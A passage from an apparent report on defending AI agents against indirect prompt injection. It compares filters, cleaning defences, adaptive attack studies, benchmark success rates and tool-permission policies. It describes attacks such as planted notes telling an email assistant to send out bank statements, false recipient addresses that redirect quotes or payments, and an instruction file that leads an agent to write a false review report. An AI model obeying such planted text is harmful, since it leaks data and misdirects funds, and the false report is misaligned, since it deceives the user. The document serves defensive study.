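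The vendor would get about 1,000 false alarms for every 9 or 10 attacks caught, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged records would be malicious. At two minutes each, an employee would need about 34 hours to check them, and might well have stopped looking carefully before reaching a real attack. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A test set can hide this problem because attacks usually make up a much larger share of it than of real traffic. Salesforce's test set, for example, had 1,608 violations in 5,212 messages.

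Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) also point out in *CommandSans* that nearly all real traffic is harmless, so almost all the disruption from a slow or oversensitive filter falls on ordinary requests.

### Why wording cannot settle what counts as an instruction

A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it would still encounter reasonable instructions written by outsiders. For example, a customer's ticket may say "please forward this to billing". If the agent's job is to route tickets, that sentence is the most useful one in the message, and deleting it would break the service. But if the agent obeys every such sentence, strangers can decide where the firm's documents go.

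The same request can be legitimate or an attack depending on who makes it. For example, an agent should send a customer copies of their own invoices but refuse a competitor who sends the same words. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer money, which is ordinary when the user types it but an attack when it comes from a document the user wanted summarized. They also describe "accidental" injection, in which there is no attacker and the model acts on an instruction meant for a human reader. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who wrote the text, for whom, and what the writer is allowed to ask. The text can't reliably establish this, because an attacker can write whatever a legitimate sender would.

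Harmless text that quotes or contains instructions can also cause false positives. An employee who reports a suspicious email will quote it, and software manuals consist largely of commands. Google had to allow for this in its search of the public web. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that cleaners may also wrongly react to professional language, such as "shall" in a contract or "management directs" in a financial document, but offers this as a hypothesis without test results.

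An attack can also work without containing an instruction. If a lead gives a false address for a real customer, the sales agent may send that customer's quote to the wrong person while following its own instructions.

### Extracting only the data the task needs

One way to rely less on wording is to decide in advance what the agent needs from a tool and discard the rest. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put a cleaning function between the tool and the agent. In their notation, the model M makes a tool call Cₜ at step t, and the harness executes it and returns the result Oₜ = Exec(Cₜ). The model then chooses its next call from the user's task Tᵤ and everything that has happened so far:

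Cₜ₊₁ = M(Tᵤ, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ))

If an attacker has planted text in the result, Oₜ becomes O′ₜ, and the next call may become C′ₜ₊₁, which serves the attacker. The defence adds a function P:

Oₜ = P(Exec(Cₜ))

Only the output of P then enters the agent's context. P consists of two modules, both of which use a language model.

Before the model sees the result of a call, ParseData prompts the model to state what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. Once the result arrives, it prompts the model again to copy out only that data. If the sales agent needs an email address from a contact record, it receives the address without the comments field, where an outsider might have left instructions.

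CheckTool is for tasks that need the whole text, such as summarizing an email. It gives the text to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If there is no tool call, the text goes through. Otherwise, CheckTool either returns an error or has the model delete the passages that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested these modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three fixed attacks. The table shows results for the strongest attack. The classifier is from Protect AI.

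| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| | Classifier | 39.2% | 31.4% | 4.1% |
| | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| | Classifier | 34.0% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
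| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32b | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| | Classifier | 37.1% | 36.3% | 6.3% |
| | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

The two modules together stopped almost every attack, but Qwen3-32b completed only about half as many harmless tasks as before. Most of that loss came from CheckTool, which cut completion to 42.3% when used alone. Yu and colleagues found that the model often mistook ordinary data for something that would trigger a tool call and deleted it, and that models that reason more made this mistake more often. But ParseData worked better with stronger reasoning. On these figures, ParseData alone looks like the better choice for most businesses, since few would accept an agent that completes only about half as many tasks.

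They also tested delimiting, the weakest form of spotlighting, which lowered the success of the same attack on Qwen3-32b only from 29.8% to 25.1%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better parsing would not stop one kind of attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and an attacker has planted a false email address for that doctor. The task needs an email address and the false one has the right format, so P keeps it, and the agent sends the payment to the attacker through a tool the user meant it to use. AgentDojo mostly tests for unauthorized tool calls, so the low success rates in the table are weak evidence of protection against this kind of attack.

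### CommandSans and AgentSentry

CommandSans classifies each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not, removes those that are, and lets the agent carry on with the rest. In one training example, an email tells its recipient to post an application and make a payment, and also contains a note telling the recipient's email assistant to send out bank statements. CommandSans should delete only the note, because it is addressed to the assistant. Das and colleagues used a small model that cannot follow instructions, because one that can might obey the planted text. They trained the first version on 4,000 harmless samples labelled by GPT-4, and added synthetic attacks for a second version.

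On AgentDojo, the second version cut attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attack success stayed above 30% on a test of questions about code, where CommandSans removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code beside them.

Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to target a simple email agent, with one email per attempt. The attackers had the source code, though not the trained model, and could see which words CommandSans deleted. They succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% without the defence. They found only two methods that worked. One altered the spelling of key words so that the classifier missed them, and Das and colleagues addressed this by training the second version on text with random characters inserted. The other, which appeared in one of 360 submissions, avoided addressing an AI directly,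 and Das and colleagues accept this as a limit of the approach. The 1.7% attack success rate against the second version comes from attacks on the first version, so it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed if they could adapt to the second.

AgentSentry waits until the model has proposed an action and then tests what that action depends on. It works in four stages:

1. After a tool returns a result and the model proposes its next action, AgentSentry saves the state of the agent and holds the action.
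2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the outside text is trying to control the agent. The answer identifies suspect passages.
3. It restores the user's request, deletes those passages and has the model choose an action again. Nothing runs during these trials.
4. If the proposed action disappears once the passages are gone, AgentSentry treats them as the cause. It leaves them out and continues the task from the cleaned text.

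The main score is the share of reruns that produce the proposed action with the original text, minus the share that produce it with the cleaned text. The published tests ran each version once, so the score is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry also compares scores over three successive tool results to catch text that gradually takes control of the agent. The system can therefore allow a request to forward a ticket if the user's own task supports it, which it could not do if it judged the sentence by itself.

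None of the 949 attacks in the main test succeeded on any of the three models. With that many cases, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.39%. Zhang and colleagues also compared cleaning the text with stopping the agent. In 560 attacked tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both prevented every attack, but the agent completed 92% of the tasks when AgentSentry cleaned the text and let it continue, and 55% when the agent was stopped at the alarm.

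Both systems have results for GPT-4o on the same type of AgentDojo attack:

| | CommandSans, second version | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the model reads the tool result | After the model proposes an action, before the harness carries it out |
| Attack success | 34.7% without it, 3.5% with it | 33.2% without it, 0% with it |
| Harmless tasks completed | 69.1% without it, 77.3% with it | 78.4% without it, 76.3% with it |
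| Added work | One pass through a small model for each result | About twice the running time and 2.5 times the tokens on harmless tasks, measured with Qwen3-Max |
| Known gaps | Instructions that don't address an AI, and malicious code | False facts, and planted text that takes effect much later |

The two teams used different versions of AgentDojo, so their attack success rates are only roughly comparable. The difference in cost may matter more to a vendor that handles large volumes of email.

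AgentSentry did worse in harder tests. In 96 longer workflows, where planted text could be stored in memory or come from several sources, 11 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attack variations to defeat specific parts of the system. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as ordinary data. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method.

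### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which researchers write once and run against every defence. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. An adaptive attack is one that somebody has designed or optimized against the particular defence under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences:

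- Three relied on prompts: spotlighting, "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt.
- Three trained the model to resist: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four were filters: Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two used a hidden check. Data Sentinel tests whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request to see whether it makes the same tool calls.

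RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection or cover it.

In every attack, the attacker proposed a text, submitted it to the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. In some tests a language model suggested the changes, and in others the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

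Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the rate for StruQ and Circuit Breakers reached 100%. The next table gives results from AgentDojo, where the automated search could make up to 800 attempts per case. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts before success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
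|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor that tested a filter only with that attack would have recorded a perfect score whether or not the filter worked. Human attackers did even better than the automated search. In the 29 cases that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

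Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. Their automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The stranger using the furniture firm's web form would see at most a reply. The success rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often attacks would succeed against a working product.

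### The case for keeping filters

Defenders can reply that a filter is useful if it stops crude attacks and makes others harder to carry out. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence and say detectors can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Most of the planted instructions that Google found on the public web were crude attacks of this kind.

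Their own results partly support the argument. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the median number of attempts before an adaptive attack succeeded from 13 to 46. But it also cut the share of tasks completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard hardly affected the agent's work, but it stopped few attacks, fixed or adaptive. An attacker with a script can easily make 46 attempts, though a firm that watches its logs may notice them.

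It is less clear whether combining filters helps. Nasr and colleagues got past several at once and concluded that adding more would not solve the problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that an attacker would find it harder to evade several signals that work in different ways, such as where a text came from and whether two models disagree about it. These positions are compatible, because three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers built in much the same way, so a text that got past one had a good chance of getting past the others.

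Later adaptive tests have not overturned the main finding. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that could see only the defended system's outputs, which is closer to an outsider's position than having the filter's score. They found that the leading defences remained vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (November 2026) reported that teams of cooperating AI agents could still find successful attacks on models that resisted earlier methods. They switched off the separate protections around Google's Gemini models, so the result doesn't show how much a filter would have added to the models' own resistance.

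## How often current models still follow planted instructions

A planted instruction that gets past the filters does harm only if the model follows it. Published rates of current models following such instructions range from well under 1% to over 90%, and a single model can have results near both ends. These rates mean little unless the reader knows what each test counted and how hard the attacker tried.

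### How a test works

Researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a set of simulated tools. The furniture firm's sales agent, for example, might be asked to draft a reply to a lead. The researchers plant an instruction in the lead with a goal the user never set, such as emailing the customer list to an outside address. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated mailbox and database to check whether the list went to that address and whether the agent drafted a proper reply. Over many cases, these results give the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed.

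Using a fixed program to check whether an attack succeeded is safer than using another language model, which the planted text might also mislead. But the program detects only the outcomes it was written to check. A program that looked only for mail to one address would record a failed attack even if the agent put the customer list in its reply.

Researchers have to measure task completion alongside attack success because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. For the same reason, they usually measure completion both with and without an attack.

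AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, helped make this design common. Its tasks are set in four simulated environments: an office suite, a workplace chat service, a bank and a travel agency. The first version combined these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. Anyone can write new attacks for AgentDojo, but many teams have reused the standard ones, which insert each goal into a fixed message.

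Those fixed attacks no longer separate strong models, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the remaining differences are mostly noise. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". GPT-5 Mini, for instance, withstood Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack but not their adaptive search.

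### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, uses newer attacks and longer office tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. *FrontierBreach* builds on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. An automated pipeline added attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's own researchers had discovered. One kind of task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, running ransomware and tampering with systems. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort.

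| Model | Maker | Attack success | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 30.0% | ±6.5 |
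| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% | ±6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 36.2% | ±6.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 37.1% | ±6.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 38.6% | ±6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
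| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 501B A23B | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor reports an average of 34.9% across its original 21 models. Adding Gemini 4 Carbon would lower the average to 33.4%. The spread matters more to a buyer than the average, since a firm's agent usually runs on one model at a time. Given the margins of error, Carbon's lead over Argon could easily be chance, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 probably isn't.

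Newer models usually followed planted instructions less often than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7. But Moonshot's rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A vendor that replaces its agent's model therefore needs to rerun the injection tests, even if the new model is better in other ways.

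PromptArmor labels the results "k=5". In tests like this, k usually stands for the number of attempts, but the label doesn't show how PromptArmor combined them. Every rate in the table is a whole multiple of 1/210, such as 5/210 for Carbon and 192/210 for Grok 4.5. So PromptArmor may have run 42 cases five times each and counted all 210 runs separately, or it may have run 210 cases five times each and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

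If Carbon's 2.4% is a rate per attempt, the margins of error are probably too narrow, because five runs of the same case tend to turn out alike. If it is instead the share of cases in which at least one of five attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt could be as low as about 0.5%. PromptArmor's statement that attacks succeeded in 34.9% of "test cases" slightly favours the second reading.

### Results from the model makers

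AI companies publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several of them use tests by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems. In one contest, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts.

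Gray Swan builds a benchmark from such contests. The version in Anthropic's system card has 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked across several models, in 37 scenarios. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. For Claude Fable 5.1, that chance was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, it was 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

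Two conditions affect this comparison, one to Anthropic's disadvantage and the other to its advantage. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other companies' models may have had theirs switched on. But the Claude models had filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model make it look worse than its rivals.

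OpenAI's main test uses GPT-Red, an AI system it built to attack its own models. OpenAI reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor also found a large improvement, but its attack success rates were about 9 times as high as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 times as high for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. PromptArmor's percentages have the same limitation.

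The most pessimistic recent result comes from another security vendor, Alice. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of the scenarios.

### Why the figures differ

Claude Opus 5 was included in enough of these tests to show how much the results depend on test design. The table shows its results with reasoning on. For Anthropic's and Gray Swan's tests, these are the results without special protections against injection.

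| Test | Where the attacks came from | How successes were counted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer's screen | An automated attacker optimized on the test scenarios | Share of all attempts | 0.18% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from public contests | One attempt | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from public contests | Any of 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| Browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | Share of all attempts | 2.09% |
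| FrontierBreach | Attacks generated by PromptArmor | "k=5" | 10.0% |
| Coding, first attacker | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models | Share of all attempts | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | A similar attacker with longer and more varied training | Share of all attempts | 90.93% |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and differ only in the attacker. The better attacker raises the rate from under 3% to over 90%. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because a real attacker would not normally know the target so well or have so many chances to practise against it. Even so, a low rate can mean the attacker was weak.

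How successes are counted can matter as much. Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was twelve times as high with fifteen attempts as with one. For the first coding attacker, a vendor could truthfully report either that 2.68% of attempts succeeded or that 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts.

A model's settings also affect how often it follows planted instructions. On the computer-screen test, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.18% to 3.57% when reasoning was off. A firm that turns reasoning down to save money may get a less resistant agent than the one tested in the system card.

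When a request to Claude Fable 5.1 looks like an attempt to misuse the model for hacking, a filter sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks occurred in those requests, and none in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter appears to have made users more vulnerable to planted instructions. But Fable 5.1 may be less resistant than this result suggests, because the filter could have diverted the attacks most likely to work. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

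Extra protections lowered the rates but did not always stop a persistent attacker. Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts, cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the stronger coding test from 56.87% to 12.80%. But at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that checks the agent's actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. However, those attacks had been developed against an older model and were not adapted to the filters.

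Comparing FrontierBreach with a system card can't show which of these differences caused the gap, because the tasks, attacks, counting methods and settings all change at once. To find out, researchers need to change one at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does this with an adaptive method drawn from a study of 14 models.

### Training models to rank instructions

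Developers have lowered these rates partly by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system, developer and user text by priority and puts tool results last. In training, the model produces several responses to each of many conversations in which these sources conflict. A grader rewards the responses that follow the higher-ranked source, and reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more likely.

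For example, a user might ask for a summary of a customer record in which someone has planted an instruction to email out the price list. The model should summarize the record and send nothing. The grader also has to check that the summary is useful, or the model may learn to abandon any task that involves suspicious text.

OpenAI gets many of its training conflicts from GPT-Red, which looks for attacks that still work as the models improve. The training has been most effective against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of these, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the model needs the facts in a tool result to do its job, and must use them while ignoring any commands in the same text.

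OpenAI used GPT-Red to both train and test GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.21% rate mostly measures how the model handles a kind of attacker it saw in training. PromptArmor's attacks did not come from GPT-Red, which may explain part of the higher rate PromptArmor found.

### When more training attacks made agents weaker

Training of this kind depends on a supply of successful attacks. A November 2026 study by a team from three universities, in Canada, China and Sweden, suggests that a larger supply is not necessarily better, although developers tend to assume it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the team ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither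 had seen.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest attack success after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

PISmith was the more effective attacker, but its attacks were less useful for training. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The retrained model may therefore have seen thousands of versions of a few tricks and hardly any examples of the rest.

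A difference of eight tasks out of 40 is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried, which makes the result more convincing. They picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, so its resistance did not come from giving up on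 tasks. When a vendor says that its agent has faced thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### What a low rate means under repetition

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.976⁵⁰). The table applies the same formula to three published rates, treating each as a rate per attempt.

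| Published rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's test) | 2% | 10% | 34% |
| 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon, FrontierBreach) | 22% | 70% | 99% |
| 7.6% (GPT-6 Astra, FrontierBreach) | 55% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If "k=5" means that PromptArmor's rates already cover five attempts, fifty attempts are ten groups of five, and Carbon's figure drops from 70% to about 22%.

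In published results, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt had the same, independent chance of success. The first coding attacker had a 2.68% success rate per attempt against Opus 5. If that rate had applied equally and independently to every attempt, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken at least 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker failed in 13. VentureBeat reported that an Anthropic system card from February 2026 gave a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt without safeguards. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 25 independent attempts, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

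Some combinations of task and tools are easy to exploit and others hardly ever are, so an average attack success rate overstates what repeated attempts achieve against a resistant agent and understates it against a weak one. Sending the same text again may also produce the same refusal.

Attempts are also not independent if either side reacts to earlier failures. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts, and a firm that notices the failures can block the sender. Anthropic cites the risk of detection as one reason why its tests are harsher than real conditions. Detection protects a SaaS agent less if the attacker can rent the same product and practise on their own account, where the target firm cannot see the failed attempts.

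An attacker may not need to target one firm repeatedly, because, as Anthropic notes, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an agent read each email and 2.4% of the agents followed the planted instruction, about 24 would follow it on average, even if the attempts were not independent.

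## Limiting which tools an agent may call, and with what arguments

Models that resist most planted instructions still follow some of them, so a firm needs a way to stop the resulting tool calls. A tool call is easier to check than an email or a web page because it always consists of a tool's name and a set of labelled arguments, which the harness can compare with written rules.

A rule can depend on the tool, its arguments, the user who made the request and the task. Under the rule, the harness allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. A refusal need not end the task, because the harness can return an error as the tool's result and let the agent try something else. Published systems differ mainly in how precise their rules are and who writes them.

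### One list per agent, or one per request

The simplest control is a fixed list of tools for each agent. The furniture firm could give its sales agent the records tool, an email tool and the quoting script, and leave out anything that deletes records or shares files. Such a list is easy to inspect, but it has to cover every task the agent will receive. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an email tool. The agent needs it when the user wants to send a colleague an update, but a fixed list also leaves it available when the user only wants a summary of unread messages, and an attacker could then use it to take data out.

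A firm can avoid this by making a new list for each request. Tool Filter, one of the defences published with AgentDojo, uses a model to pick the tools the user's request needs and removes the others before the agent starts. Outsiders' text can't influence the list because none has entered the context yet.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, apply the same timing to files and network addresses as well as tools. ClawGuard works as follows:

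1. The organization sets baseline rules once, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. No later rule can override them.
2. Before the first tool call, a model reads only the user's request and writes rules for this task. They list the commands, file paths and network destinations that the task needs or should avoid.
3. The user reviews these rules and can change them.
4. Software checks every call against both sets. It blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows what is on a permitted list and asks the user about the rest. If one part of a call is forbidden, the whole call fails.

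Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six sets of attacks. In the three sets that planted instructions in ordinary content, the models already resisted at least 92% of attacks without ClawGuard, which left little room for improvement. Attacks through tool descriptions and add-on instruction files were much more effective. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, ClawGuard reduced the average attack success rate across the five models from 37.9% to 10.5%. On SkillInject, which uses instruction files, it reduced the rate from 34.3% to 8.3%. A language model rather than a fixed program judged whether each attack had succeeded.

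On separate benchmarks of harmless work, agents kept 87.4% of their original task completion when ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, and 95.1% when a user could approve up to three calls per task. The attack tests used the stricter setting, so the low attack rates and the 95.1% come from different configurations. Attacks may succeed more often when a user can approve calls, because the user may approve an attacker's call.

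Some of the remaining attacks used only permitted tool calls. In one, an instruction file for reviewing websites told the agent to give certain sites a high score without examining them. The agent used its normal tools and wrote a false report, so rules restricting tools and destinations could not block the attack.

### The permitted tool with the attacker's argument

Suppose a salesperson asks the sales agent to email a new quote to a hotel that is already a customer. The allowlist includes the email tool because the agent needs it for this task. One of the morning's leads contains a false note that the hotel's purchasing manager has a new email address, and the agent sends the quote there. The agent used the right tool for a task the salesperson had set, but it sent the quote to someone other than the customer.

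In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) use the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep a tool the task needs but change a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, an account or a file path. No list of allowed tool names can stop these attacks, even if it is carefully tailored to the task.

AgentDojo may understate the problem of attacks that need only the tools the user's task already requires. Li and colleagues compared the tools needed for the user's task with those needed for the attacker's goal in each of the benchmark's 629 attack cases. In 524 cases the attacker needed at least one extra tool, and in 85 the user's own tools were enough. The other 20 didn't fit either group. A perfect filter on tool names could therefore score well on the benchmark while stopping none of those 85. Such within-tool cases made up 29% of the banking attacks but only 7.5% of those in the office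 suite, because a payment task already requires the tool a thief would use.

For the hotel's quote, the firm needs a rule that the recipient must match the address in the customer's record. It also has to check who supplied the value that a rule relies on. If a rule lets the agent open only the record of the company named in a lead, a stranger can still choose which record it opens, because the stranger writes that name and can enter any company. The firm would do better to have the salesperson choose the company, or to match the company with a sender address that the firm has verified.

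### Progent: rules that can shrink but not grow unseen

Progent's rules apply to arguments as well as tool names. One rule might allow the agent to read the 20 most recent emails, and another might let it send chat messages only to Alice. Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a model write them from the user's request. The request may not contain all the necessary details. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it has read the email, so Progent lets the model revise the rules after a tool result. This brings back the original danger, because an attacker may have planted text in the result to get the model to widen the agent's permissions.

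Shi and colleagues deal with this by separating the proposal from the decision to accept it. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for any call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

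A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Planted text can still mislead the model that proposes the rules, but it cannot loosen the rules without someone's approval. The proof doesn't show that the first policy was right. If that policy allowed email to any address, every later policy could too.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, and the figures mostly measure how well the model wrote the rules. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.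 Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review took relatively little work.

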